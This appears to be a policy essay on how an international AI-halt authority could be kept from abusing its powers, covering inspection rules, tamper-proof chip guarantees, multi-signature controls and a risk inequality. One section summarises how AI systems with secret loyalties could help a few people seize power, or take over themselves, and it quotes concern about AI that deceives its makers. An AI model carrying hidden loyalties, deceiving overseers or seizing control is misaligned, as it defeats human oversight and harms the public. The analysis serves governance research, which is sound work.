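Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's "managed access" rules, a state that receives a challenge inspection can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way. The treaty text published by FAS also requires the boundary that the accuser draws around a site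 to run at least 10 metres outside any building and not cut through existing security fences.

Managed access, which lets an inspected site cover sensitive equipment, would have made some of the spying in Iraq harder. It has a fairly long record, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's broader inspection rules of 1997 allow it. But a site that is breaking the rules can use the same covers to hide evidence.

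Letting the host hide sensitive items from inspectors would protect less in a data centre than in a chemical factory. A factory can switch off its computers during an inspection because they are incidental, but an AI inspector needs to see what the computers are doing. The host could still hide customers' names, guard posts and neighbouring buildings. To protect the computation itself, it would need something like the "information barriers" that nuclear scientists have developed for warheads. These instruments keep their measurements secret and show the inspector only whether the object passed. Britain and Norway built and tested a prototype, but no arms treaty has yet relied on one.

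### The vote that can stop an inspection

The same convention guards against inspections requested in bad faith. The executive council of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, can cancel an inspection within 12 hours of the request if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Cancelling requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, which is 31 of 41 according to the membership figure given by the Washington think tank FDD (2024). Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the council decides afterwards that the accuser abused the right to request inspections, it can consider making that state pay some of the cost.

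Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. The MIRI draft instead requires unanimous approval, which would stop nearly all abusive inspections but could let a founding member protect an ally that is cheating. The chemical weapons rule couldn't work in a two-member council, because excluding the accuser and the accused might leave nobody to vote. In the fifteen-seat version, twelve members would have to agree to cancel an inspection.

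Nobody knows how well the rule works, because no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in April 1997. In the early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention but never requested an inspection. After a chemical attack killed about 43 people in Douma, Syria, in April 2018, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory". The OPCW's staff continue to prepare for one, according to its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

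No government has used the power to demand an inspection, so the protection against abuse has had no drawbacks so far. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing and embarrass them, or that the accused would demand one in return. An AI authority could not let this power go unused if hidden data centres were a real danger. Routine visits to sites chosen partly at random would help, since no government would have to make an accusation. The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections at declared chemical plants.

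### Separating inspectors, judges and attackers

Inspectors have less power to sell or abuse if they can't punish anyone. The OPCW's staff can't open an investigation on their own initiative, as its director-general reminded governments (OPCW, 2025), and only member states can act against a violator. UNMOVIC required most of its inspectors to be UN employees, which separated them from the governments that might use what they saw.

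Rules that limit abuse can also delay enforcement. In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in three attacks in March 2017. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks, whereas a secret AI training run might be over in a few months.

The MIRI draft only partly separates the roles of investigator, judge and enforcer. Its technical body inspects and its council imposes most penalties, but under Article XII a single government can collect the evidence, judge it and carry out a strike. Requiring someone other than the accuser to confirm the evidence would address this. Defenders of the draft would object that a veto or a slow vote might be fatal in an emergency. A small standing panel of technical experts from several countries, with a deadline of a day or two, might satisfy both sides, though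 no arms treaty has given such a panel control over the use of force.

People and companies also need somewhere to appeal. The ombudsperson for some UN sanctions has had success, but an appeal body works only as long as powerful members let it. The World Trade Organization's appeals court stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges until too few were left. An AI council that chose its judges by consensus could lose its court in the same way. Giving judges long fixed terms and keeping them in office until their successors arrive would make this harder.

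A violator could also use an appeal to delay enforcement. One compromise would be to keep the disputed chips switched off during the case and make the authority pay compensation if it lost. The shutdown would still be hard on a small company, but the risk of having to pay compensation would give officials a reason to be careful.

### Powers that expire

If a power expires unless governments renew it, those who want to keep it have to persuade governments again. The law behind the American phone-records programme had an expiry date, which Congress extended several times before letting the law lapse in March 2020, though the FBI could still use it for investigations already under way. An expiry date achieves little when one person can renew the power alone, as American presidents routinely do with national emergencies. Renewal should therefore require a vote, and preferably new evidence.

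Expiry can also end a useful agreement at a bad time. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no new treaty to replace it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. This kept it in force, but countries without nuclear weapons lost one of their best chances to bargain over disarmament.

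If the council's two founders disagree about whether to keep the halt, the outcome depends on whether the agreement continues or expires by default. The MIRI draft has no end date, which favours the founder that wants to keep the halt. If the whole agreement expired every five years unless renewed, the founder that wanted to resume training could end it by doing nothing. This is a serious objection to an expiry date for the ban on large training runs. The objection is much weaker for powers to monitor researchers or access their employment records, because governments could let those powers lapse and later restore them without restarting a race.

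### Chips that prove a rule was kept

Three reports from April 2025, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describe hardware that would give inspectors less to see. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. Their name for the whole device is a flexHEG. It would work roughly as follows:

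1. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can check what the chip is doing.
2. The guarantee processors in a cluster exchange signed messages and combine their results.
3. A regulator receives a signed statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10^24 operations to train. The statement does not reveal the exact number, the code or the data.
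4. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys. It could also ruin the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

A device that only verified owners' claims would block much of the spying that inspections make possible, because nobody would need to copy a model to check its size. Owners would also know exactly what they were proving, and could refuse an illegal demand. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore argues that such a device would not significantly increase governments' ability to abuse their power. That seems too optimistic for a halt, because the MIRI draft requires operators to power down chips whose use inspectors can't verify, so refusing to prove something could put a company out of business.

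The choice of which facts chips must prove matters as much as the cryptography. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, want chips to report only a limited set of facts, and ask who would oversee the verifiers. But their examples include snapshots of a model's weights, which a thief would want. A yes-or-no answer about the number of operations is much safer.

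Rival states would also have to trust the device. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design so that anyone can examine it. In case that isn't enough, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs each supply a guarantee processor, and that the device lock if the two processors give different results. The blocs could also build separate cases, one inside the other. A back door in one bloc's part would then be useless without a matching one in the other's. Other countries would be safe as long as the two blocs didn't collude, but that is less reassuring if the same two blocs run the authority.

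Nvidia already sells AI chips with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while customers use the chips and can prove what software is running. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes designs that build on existing chips with new firmware or added hardware, and others that start from scratch. But in October 2025 American researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract its secret keys with equipment costing less than $1,000 and use them to forge proof of what software is running. A government trying to cheat would have physical access to every server in the country.

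Nobody is known to have built a complete device that rival states would trust. In November 2026 Fithian told Nautilus that verification tools were still in development and would probably take some time to become reliable. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the US government to speed up this work and to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. In the meantime, inspectors could measure power use and network traffic from outside the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is unclear whether such methods would cover every case.

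### Updates that need several signatures

A guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as by refusing to continue a training run that had reached the limit. Whoever writes the rules would then have direct control over the world's AI chips. Aarne and Petrie propose dividing that control. Each device would accept new rules only if every member of a small group of major states or blocs had signed them. The rules would expire after about three months, and a device without current rules would lock. If the signers couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones.

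If rival governments all had to sign each new rule, one government could not add a rule that hurt only its rivals, because they would refuse to sign. Sastry and colleagues compare this kind of control to the locks on nuclear weapons that take more than one person to open. They also point out that every party with a veto gains enormous power over what others may do.

Extensions need only a majority of signatures so that no single signer can block them. If they had to be unanimous, a government that had secretly found a way round the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. With three signers and a majority rule, any two could still threaten the third. If extensions are easier to obtain, a government might also agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres.

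The authority could instead adopt new rules by vote. If a rule needs *k* votes out of *n*, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes. With fifteen equal votes and a threshold of ten, six votes would block a rule. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto, because other countries might vote together to slow down a type of chip that only one country uses.

They also suggest two limits that no signer could remove:

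- Every device would always allow small computations, and perhaps some approved models, whatever happened to the rules. They compare this to a bill of rights. It would keep governments from using the chips to censor small models, but early versions of the hardware probably couldn't support it.
- Rules could only become looser over time. This would prevent a government from adding surveillance later. It would also prevent the authority from responding to a new danger, so the first rules would have to be very strict.

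A licence for each device is much easier to abuse. If a government had to renew every chip's licence, it could let one newspaper's licences lapse and call it an administrative delay. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states, so that they could switch a user off only if all of them agreed. This would protect dissidents, but it would equally protect anyone violating the halt who had an ally among those states.

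Requiring multiple signatures, a common safeguard in cryptocurrency, can fail if the signers are deceived. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve large transfers. The hackers changed what the signers saw on their screens, so the signers approved the theft without knowing it. Officials approving thousands of lines of code every three months could make the same mistake.

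### Buterin's all-or-nothing signal

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin proposes a system that can't single anyone out. Buterin co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network and generally prefers decentralised solutions. He would first make people legally liable for harm done with AI, and would turn to hardware controls only if liability seemed too weak.

Under one proposal, industrial AI chips would need three signatures each week to keep running, one from each of three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would work on every chip, so nobody could approve one company's chips without approving everyone's. Consumer hardware would be exempt. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment.

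Buterin's signal is probably the best protection against using permission as leverage. The US government singled out Anthropic in June 2026, and it could not have used this signal to do so. The signal would also stop military chips if armed forces bought the same hardware. Buterin expects ordinary regulations to exempt armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI disaster.

The signal can't target a single company. This protects innocent companies from being singled out, but it also means the authority could stop a violator only by switching off hospitals' AI too, so it would rarely dare to act. And because all three bodies must sign for the chips to keep running, any one of them could halt the industry and demand something in return. Aarne and Petrie's majority extension avoids this problem but makes a real emergency stop harder.

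The signal is also meant for a short pause. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would make up for a 90 percent cut in computing power in about two years and a 99 percent cut in about four, though progress might be slower with so few chips for experiments. Nobody has built the system, and it wouldn't work on chips that people already own.

### The hardwired pause

Under the hardwired pause, factories would make only chips that can run AI models but not train them, and the authority would have little reason to ask who owned the chips or how they were used. In an article in Mint, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest that some chips could have a single approved model built permanently into their circuits. A start-up called Taalas already makes such chips and says it can begin shipping new ones about two months after receiving a model's weights. These chips have sold poorly because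 companies replace their best models so often, which would not be a problem during a pause.

This design protects ordinary users best because it doesn't rely on an official's promise. According to the paper, it needs strict monitoring of factories as well as the register of older chips. The paper also warns that companies whose models were approved before the pause could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them. The proposal would allow scientific reserves, under international control, where researchers could still use training chips for declared work, though someone would have to decide whom to admit.

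The power to approve models could become a means of censorship. A government might approve only models that avoid certain subjects, and if a model were built into a chip, that restriction would last as long as the chip ran. Judging models only on dangerous abilities, and approving several from competing companies and countries, would be safer.

Replacing most of the training chips would also make a pause slower to reverse, because governments that wanted to resume AI development would need years to make new ones. The delay would give everyone time to notice a country breaking away, but it would also prolong a pause that turned out to be a mistake.

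Chips specialised for inference are on the market, but no government has required them, and nobody has tested whether a determined state could adapt large numbers of them for training.

### Whether chips can recognise danger

The blogger thedavidsj looked for a way to detect only dangerous computing while preserving other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The flexHEG reports partly support this conclusion. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system searching software for security flaws. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so no chip can detect the difference. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write an on-chip program to determine whether an arbitrary computation is dangerous.

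To enforce a halt, an authority only needs to verify how much computation went into training a model, and a chip might be able to prove this without revealing anything else. But companies now train models partly on the models' own attempts at solving problems, and generating those attempts involves the same computation as answering a customer. To tell the two apart, the chip would have to track how the results were used.

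The blogger therefore seems right about dangerous uses, and possibly too pessimistic about large training runs. But counting operations would be enough only until someone trained a model that was dangerous to run, and none of these designs can be used to check whether people are using a model dangerously while keeping their activity private.

### Which safeguard fits which abuse

| Abuse | Best safeguard | Record by late 2026 | Gap that remains |
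|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors spy or choose targets | Managed access, with chips that give yes-or-no answers | Managed access is in use for chemical and nuclear sites; the full chip design is unbuilt | The register still shows where the chips are |
| Monitoring spreads to ordinary people | Fixed limits and inference-only chips | Numerical limits have worked for nuclear tests; no government requires the chips | Better algorithms make small, older machines matter |
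| Officials hide mistakes or punish researchers | Independent appeal and deadlines for releasing documents | Mixed results in several countries and international bodies | Some member states have no independent courts |
| Governments sell permission for favours | Rules or signals that apply to every chip alike | Designed only | Exemptions, and any body that can block the signal |
| False accusations lead to sanctions or strikes | Inspections that go ahead unless three-quarters object, with outside confirmation before any attack | The voting rule has existed since 1997 without a single use | A powerful state may attack without waiting |
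| One member captures the authority | Elected seats and rules that need several signatures | Elected seats exist at the OPCW; the signatures for AI chips are only designed | Two founders could collude, or pressure smaller members |
| Powers outlast the danger | A separate expiry date for each intrusive power | Some powers have lapsed, but governments renew many routinely | The ban on large training runs may be too risky to let lapse |

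## The risk of abuse compared with the risk of having no authority

Defenders of a halt accept that governments might abuse it, but think people would abuse superintelligence far more. Scher and colleagues expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with help from government agencies and with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, between one and ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and others would have little chance of removing them. A halt would stop anyone from getting that power and give governments time to work out who should control such a system.

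Scher and colleagues argue this only briefly, and their figure of one to ten people is a guess. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains in more detail how so few people could take over a country.

### How a small group could seize power

Anyone who tries to seize power today needs a lot of help. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Commanders later testified that they had received orders to drag lawmakers out and had not carried them out. The lawmakers voted against martial law within three hours, and Yoon gave up. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove the need for such helpers:

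- A head of government or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. The leader might begin for ordinary reasons, such as saving money, and find later that nobody was left who could refuse an order.
- The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems. An army might buy autonomous robots that passed every security test and then turned on the government. Since AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to later models.
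- A few senior people could keep the best system for themselves and use it to develop weapons, hack computers, plan strategy and persuade the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company where an executive and a few trusted researchers do this with a model that nobody outside has seen.

These methods work only if the AI is very capable and actually obeys the plotters. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could hardly use human staff to control it at the same time. An attempted coup could therefore end with the AI in charge.

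A halt would do most to prevent the third kind of coup, because no company could train a system far ahead of everyone else's. It would do less to prevent the first, because governments could keep using existing models. In his March essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that a cheap model could look at a frame from each of America's 100 million security cameras every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year. He expected the price to fall tenfold each year, though a halt would probably slow that fall.

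Davidson and colleagues also propose remedies that don't require a halt. AI companies should forbid uses that could support a coup, check their models for secret loyalties, and give several independent parties access to their best systems. Governments should buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* similarly denies that the only options are open models without safety rules and a few laboratories in control of everything. If these measures worked, preventing tyranny would be a weaker reason for a halt. But the executives and officials who would have to adopt them include the people best placed to stage a coup.

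### Whether governments would be safer

Patel accepts that it is crazy to let private companies develop superintelligence, but sees no reason to expect governments to do better. In the same essay, Patel wrote that "nobody is qualified to steward the development of superintelligence" and warned that vague safety terms would help a would-be despot.

This is a good argument against a government takeover of the AI companies. It applies less well to a halt, which would forbid everyone, including the governments enforcing it, to build superintelligence. The argument would apply fully if the authority later ran the only project allowed to build superintelligence. Patel has also become more worried about the alternative. In an October interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), Patel called an AI takeover "very plausible"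 if future systems greatly outnumber and outthink people and are as willing to deceive them as today's systems are.

The blogger who rejected the comparison between chips and uranium goes further than Patel. The blogger thinks that whoever ran a strict system of chip control might use it to make a tyranny permanent, and that this could be worse than no future at all because it could bring vast suffering and very little freedom. The blogger suspects that strict controls would add more danger than they removed, especially while democracy is weakening.

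Billions of people live under authoritarian governments today, and hardly anyone thinks it would be better if those people had never existed. That view is more plausible for people under a regime that used advanced AI to watch and punish everyone for centuries. But a halt would deny the regime the most useful tools for doing this, at least until the halt ended.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing personally, says governments should work hard to build the ability to restrain AI. But Carlsmith doubts that anything like a world government would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the danger from AI. International restraint tends to concentrate power, and Carlsmith worries most about bodies that would also oversee safety research and approve further development.

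### A simple way to compare the risks

These disagreements are easier to see in an inequality. A halt is worth its risk if

*a*·*C* + *r*·*T* > *t*·*T* + *k*

- *a* is the amount by which the halt cuts the chance of a catastrophe, such as AI killing everyone.
- *C* is how bad that catastrophe would be.
- *r* is the amount by which the halt cuts the chance of a tyranny that relies on superintelligence.
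- *t* is the chance of tyranny that the authority itself adds.
- *T* is how bad a tyranny would be.
- *k* is the cost of ordinary abuses, such as spying or selling permits, plus the benefits of AI that people lose by waiting.

Suppose that a halt cuts the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, as it would if it halved a 10 percent risk, and, for simplicity, that *r* and *k* are zero. The halt is then worthwhile if 0.05·*C* is greater than *t*·*T*. If tyranny is exactly as bad as the catastrophe, the halt is no longer worthwhile once the authority adds more than 5 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. If tyranny is twice as bad, that threshold falls to 2.5 points.

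Rearranging the inequality gives the highest acceptable value of *t*, which is *r* + (*a*·*C* − *k*)/*T*. The table shows how much this value changes under different assumptions. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities.

| *a* (points) | *r* (points) | *k* | Badness of tyranny | Highest acceptable *t* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | *T* = *C* | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | *T* = 2*C* | 2.5 |
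| 5 | 2 | 0 | *T* = 2*C* | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 percent of *C* | *T* = 2*C* | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | *T* = 2*C* | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | *T* = 2*C* | 20 |

Some experts would consider the last row reasonable, though it may look extreme. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. A halt that reduced this to 10 percent would make *a* 40 points. Someone who agreed with Christiano might therefore support an authority even after accepting most of what its critics say about abuse.

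The decision is much closer for someone who puts the benefit at 5 points. The limit of 2.5 points in the second row is almost exactly what Caplan's guesses imply for an authority that made a single world state ten points more likely.

### Which terms each side disputes

| Term | Defenders of a halt | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Large, because alignment is unlikely to succeed in time | Small, because the danger is exaggerated or a halt would leak |
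| *r* | Large, because a handful of people would control superintelligence | Small, because many companies would compete, and existing models already help a tyrant |
| *t* | Small, if the powers are narrow and several countries share control | Large, because governments stretch their powers and keep them |
| *T* compared with *C* | Lower, because people could probably survive a tyranny and recover | Possibly higher, if the tyranny never ended |
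| *k* | Small beside extinction, especially as people keep today's AI | Large, because people would die waiting for better medicine, or AI development might never restart |

The terms are not independent, which weakens some of the arguments made most confidently. Superintelligence can't both kill everyone and keep a dictator in power. Someone who thinks it has an 80 percent chance of escaping human control can assign at most 20 percent to a tyrant who controls it. Scher and colleagues think companies are not on track to solve alignment, so their case depends mainly on *a*. Their point about one to ten people should matter most to readers who expect alignment to succeed.

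Critics have a similar difficulty with *t* and *T*. The authority could fairly easily become an oppressive agency that outlived its purpose, but that would be far less bad than extinction. A tyranny worse than extinction would have to control armies, succession and information throughout the world, and a body that counts chips would have little such control. Multiplying the probability of the milder outcome by the badness of the worse one is misleading.

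The size of *k* depends partly on whose lives count. About 60 million people die each year. If a thirty-year halt delayed treatments that would have saved a tenth of them, about 180 million people would die who could have been saved, or a little over 2 percent of the world's population. If only people alive today count, those deaths would cancel almost half the benefit of a 5-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so anyone who gives them much weight will find *k* tiny by comparison.

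Katja Grace says the stakes of too much regulation are minuscule compared with those of too little. The blogger wolajacy disagrees, largely because the two make different predictions about whether the halt would end. If AI development never restarted, later generations would lose the benefits too, and *k* would grow along with *C*.

### How much force a halt would need

The value of *t* depends partly on how strongly governments are tempted to cheat. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. If so, an authority would have to indefinitely watch every member closely and threaten severe punishment.

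Carlsmith thinks the incentives may be less harsh, and gives an example with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the chance that everyone dies by 40 percentage points, and winning the race may not be worth that.

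Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side is willing to cooperate if it believes the other will, so the authority's main job is to reassure each of them that the other will cooperate. Counting chips at large data centres might be enough to do that, with much less need for raids and threats.

Carlsmith admits that the example fails if one leader doesn't believe in the danger, because that leader will want to rush no matter what the others do. President Trump's enthusiasm for superintelligence makes this a serious problem now. Because the example depends on what leaders believe, governments could make the authority less intrusive by first persuading each other that the danger is real.

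### Why delay makes a halt more intrusive

An authority would probably need wider powers if governments waited. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, lists fifteen developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model and better algorithms. Once an algorithm is published, nobody can make researchers around the world forget it. Six developments are difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to owners whom nobody can trace. Only four are reversible, and three of those are political, such as a government's refusal to accept inspectors.

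Algorithms may also be improving much faster than the threefold yearly rate in the MIRI draft. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year. At that rate, the draft's limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip after about eight months rather than after two and a half years.

Dangerous models would be an even bigger problem, because training one might take 100,000 chips, but a few could run it. Governments couldn't solve this by ordering the developer to delete the model, because training creates many copies and nobody knows how to prove that all of them are gone. The files for the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett would want at least continued surveillance of the developer and monitoring of what its chips were doing.

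Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do enough AI research to help build a more harmful successor, even if the model itself is harmless. Such models may not be far off. In the October interview, according to Hot Air, Patel said that someone at Anthropic expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months, but wouldn't explain why. One insider's forecast is weak evidence, but if it is right, an authority that began work in late 2027 might be too late to leave ordinary users alone.

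*Would concentration of power be bad* considers the danger of cheap AI-designed weapons and reaches a similar conclusion, that the more widely AI spreads early on, the more invasive and less effective later enforcement becomes. Campaigners therefore want governments to act soon. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them not to wait for another warning shot. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

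### Laws written in a panic

Governments that waited for a disaster would also have less time to write safeguards. The NSA's phone-records programme relied on the Patriot Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Diplomats spent about twelve years negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes careful protections against abusive inspections. Two cases prove little, and a frightened public might accept a bad system even if a better draft existed. But legislators would at least have a finished draft to copy.

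There are also reasons to wait. An authority that started earlier would have more years to go wrong. At a constant yearly risk of 1 percent, running for 30 years instead of 25 would add about 4 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. Waiting might also give engineers time to finish chips that can prove compliance without revealing anything else. And people may not yet understand the danger well enough to consent to such an authority or oversee it. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces the debate with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

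Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. Another weakness of this argument is that officials could use it in any year to demand new powers without new evidence. The argument isn't necessarily wrong, but this weakness is a good reason to give early powers an expiry date.

On balance, an authority built late would probably be more intrusive, because it might have to monitor millions of people instead of a few hundred large buildings. An early authority would add some risk by existing for more years. Someone who supports an early halt could therefore oppose a late one. Suppose tyranny is twice as bad as catastrophe, and an early halt would cut the chance of catastrophe by 5 points and add 1 point to the chance of tyranny. The early halt would easily pass the test. A late halt would fail if it cut the chance of catastrophe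 by only 3 points, because chips and algorithms had spread, and added 3 points to the chance of tyranny. Better evidence of danger could strengthen the case for a late halt by raising the estimate of *a*.

### Preparing for a halt without starting one

Governments could also prepare now and decide later. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is quite strong. Barnett suggests locating existing chips, keeping chip production in a few countries, requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities, and developing better ways to monitor chips. The United States and China could start by telling each other where their largest data centres are. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version of their agreement, which begins with transparency and measures to build trust.

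These steps would cost much less than a halt, but they differ in how easily a government could abuse them. A list of the largest data centres would reveal little that satellites and company announcements don't already show. Barnett would also require new chips to prove their location in order to work, and would discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. A university that couldn't buy its own chips would then need permission from a few companies to do its research, and those companies would have a record of its work. These two measures would put much of the system needed for surveillance and favouritism in place before anyone had agreed to a halt.
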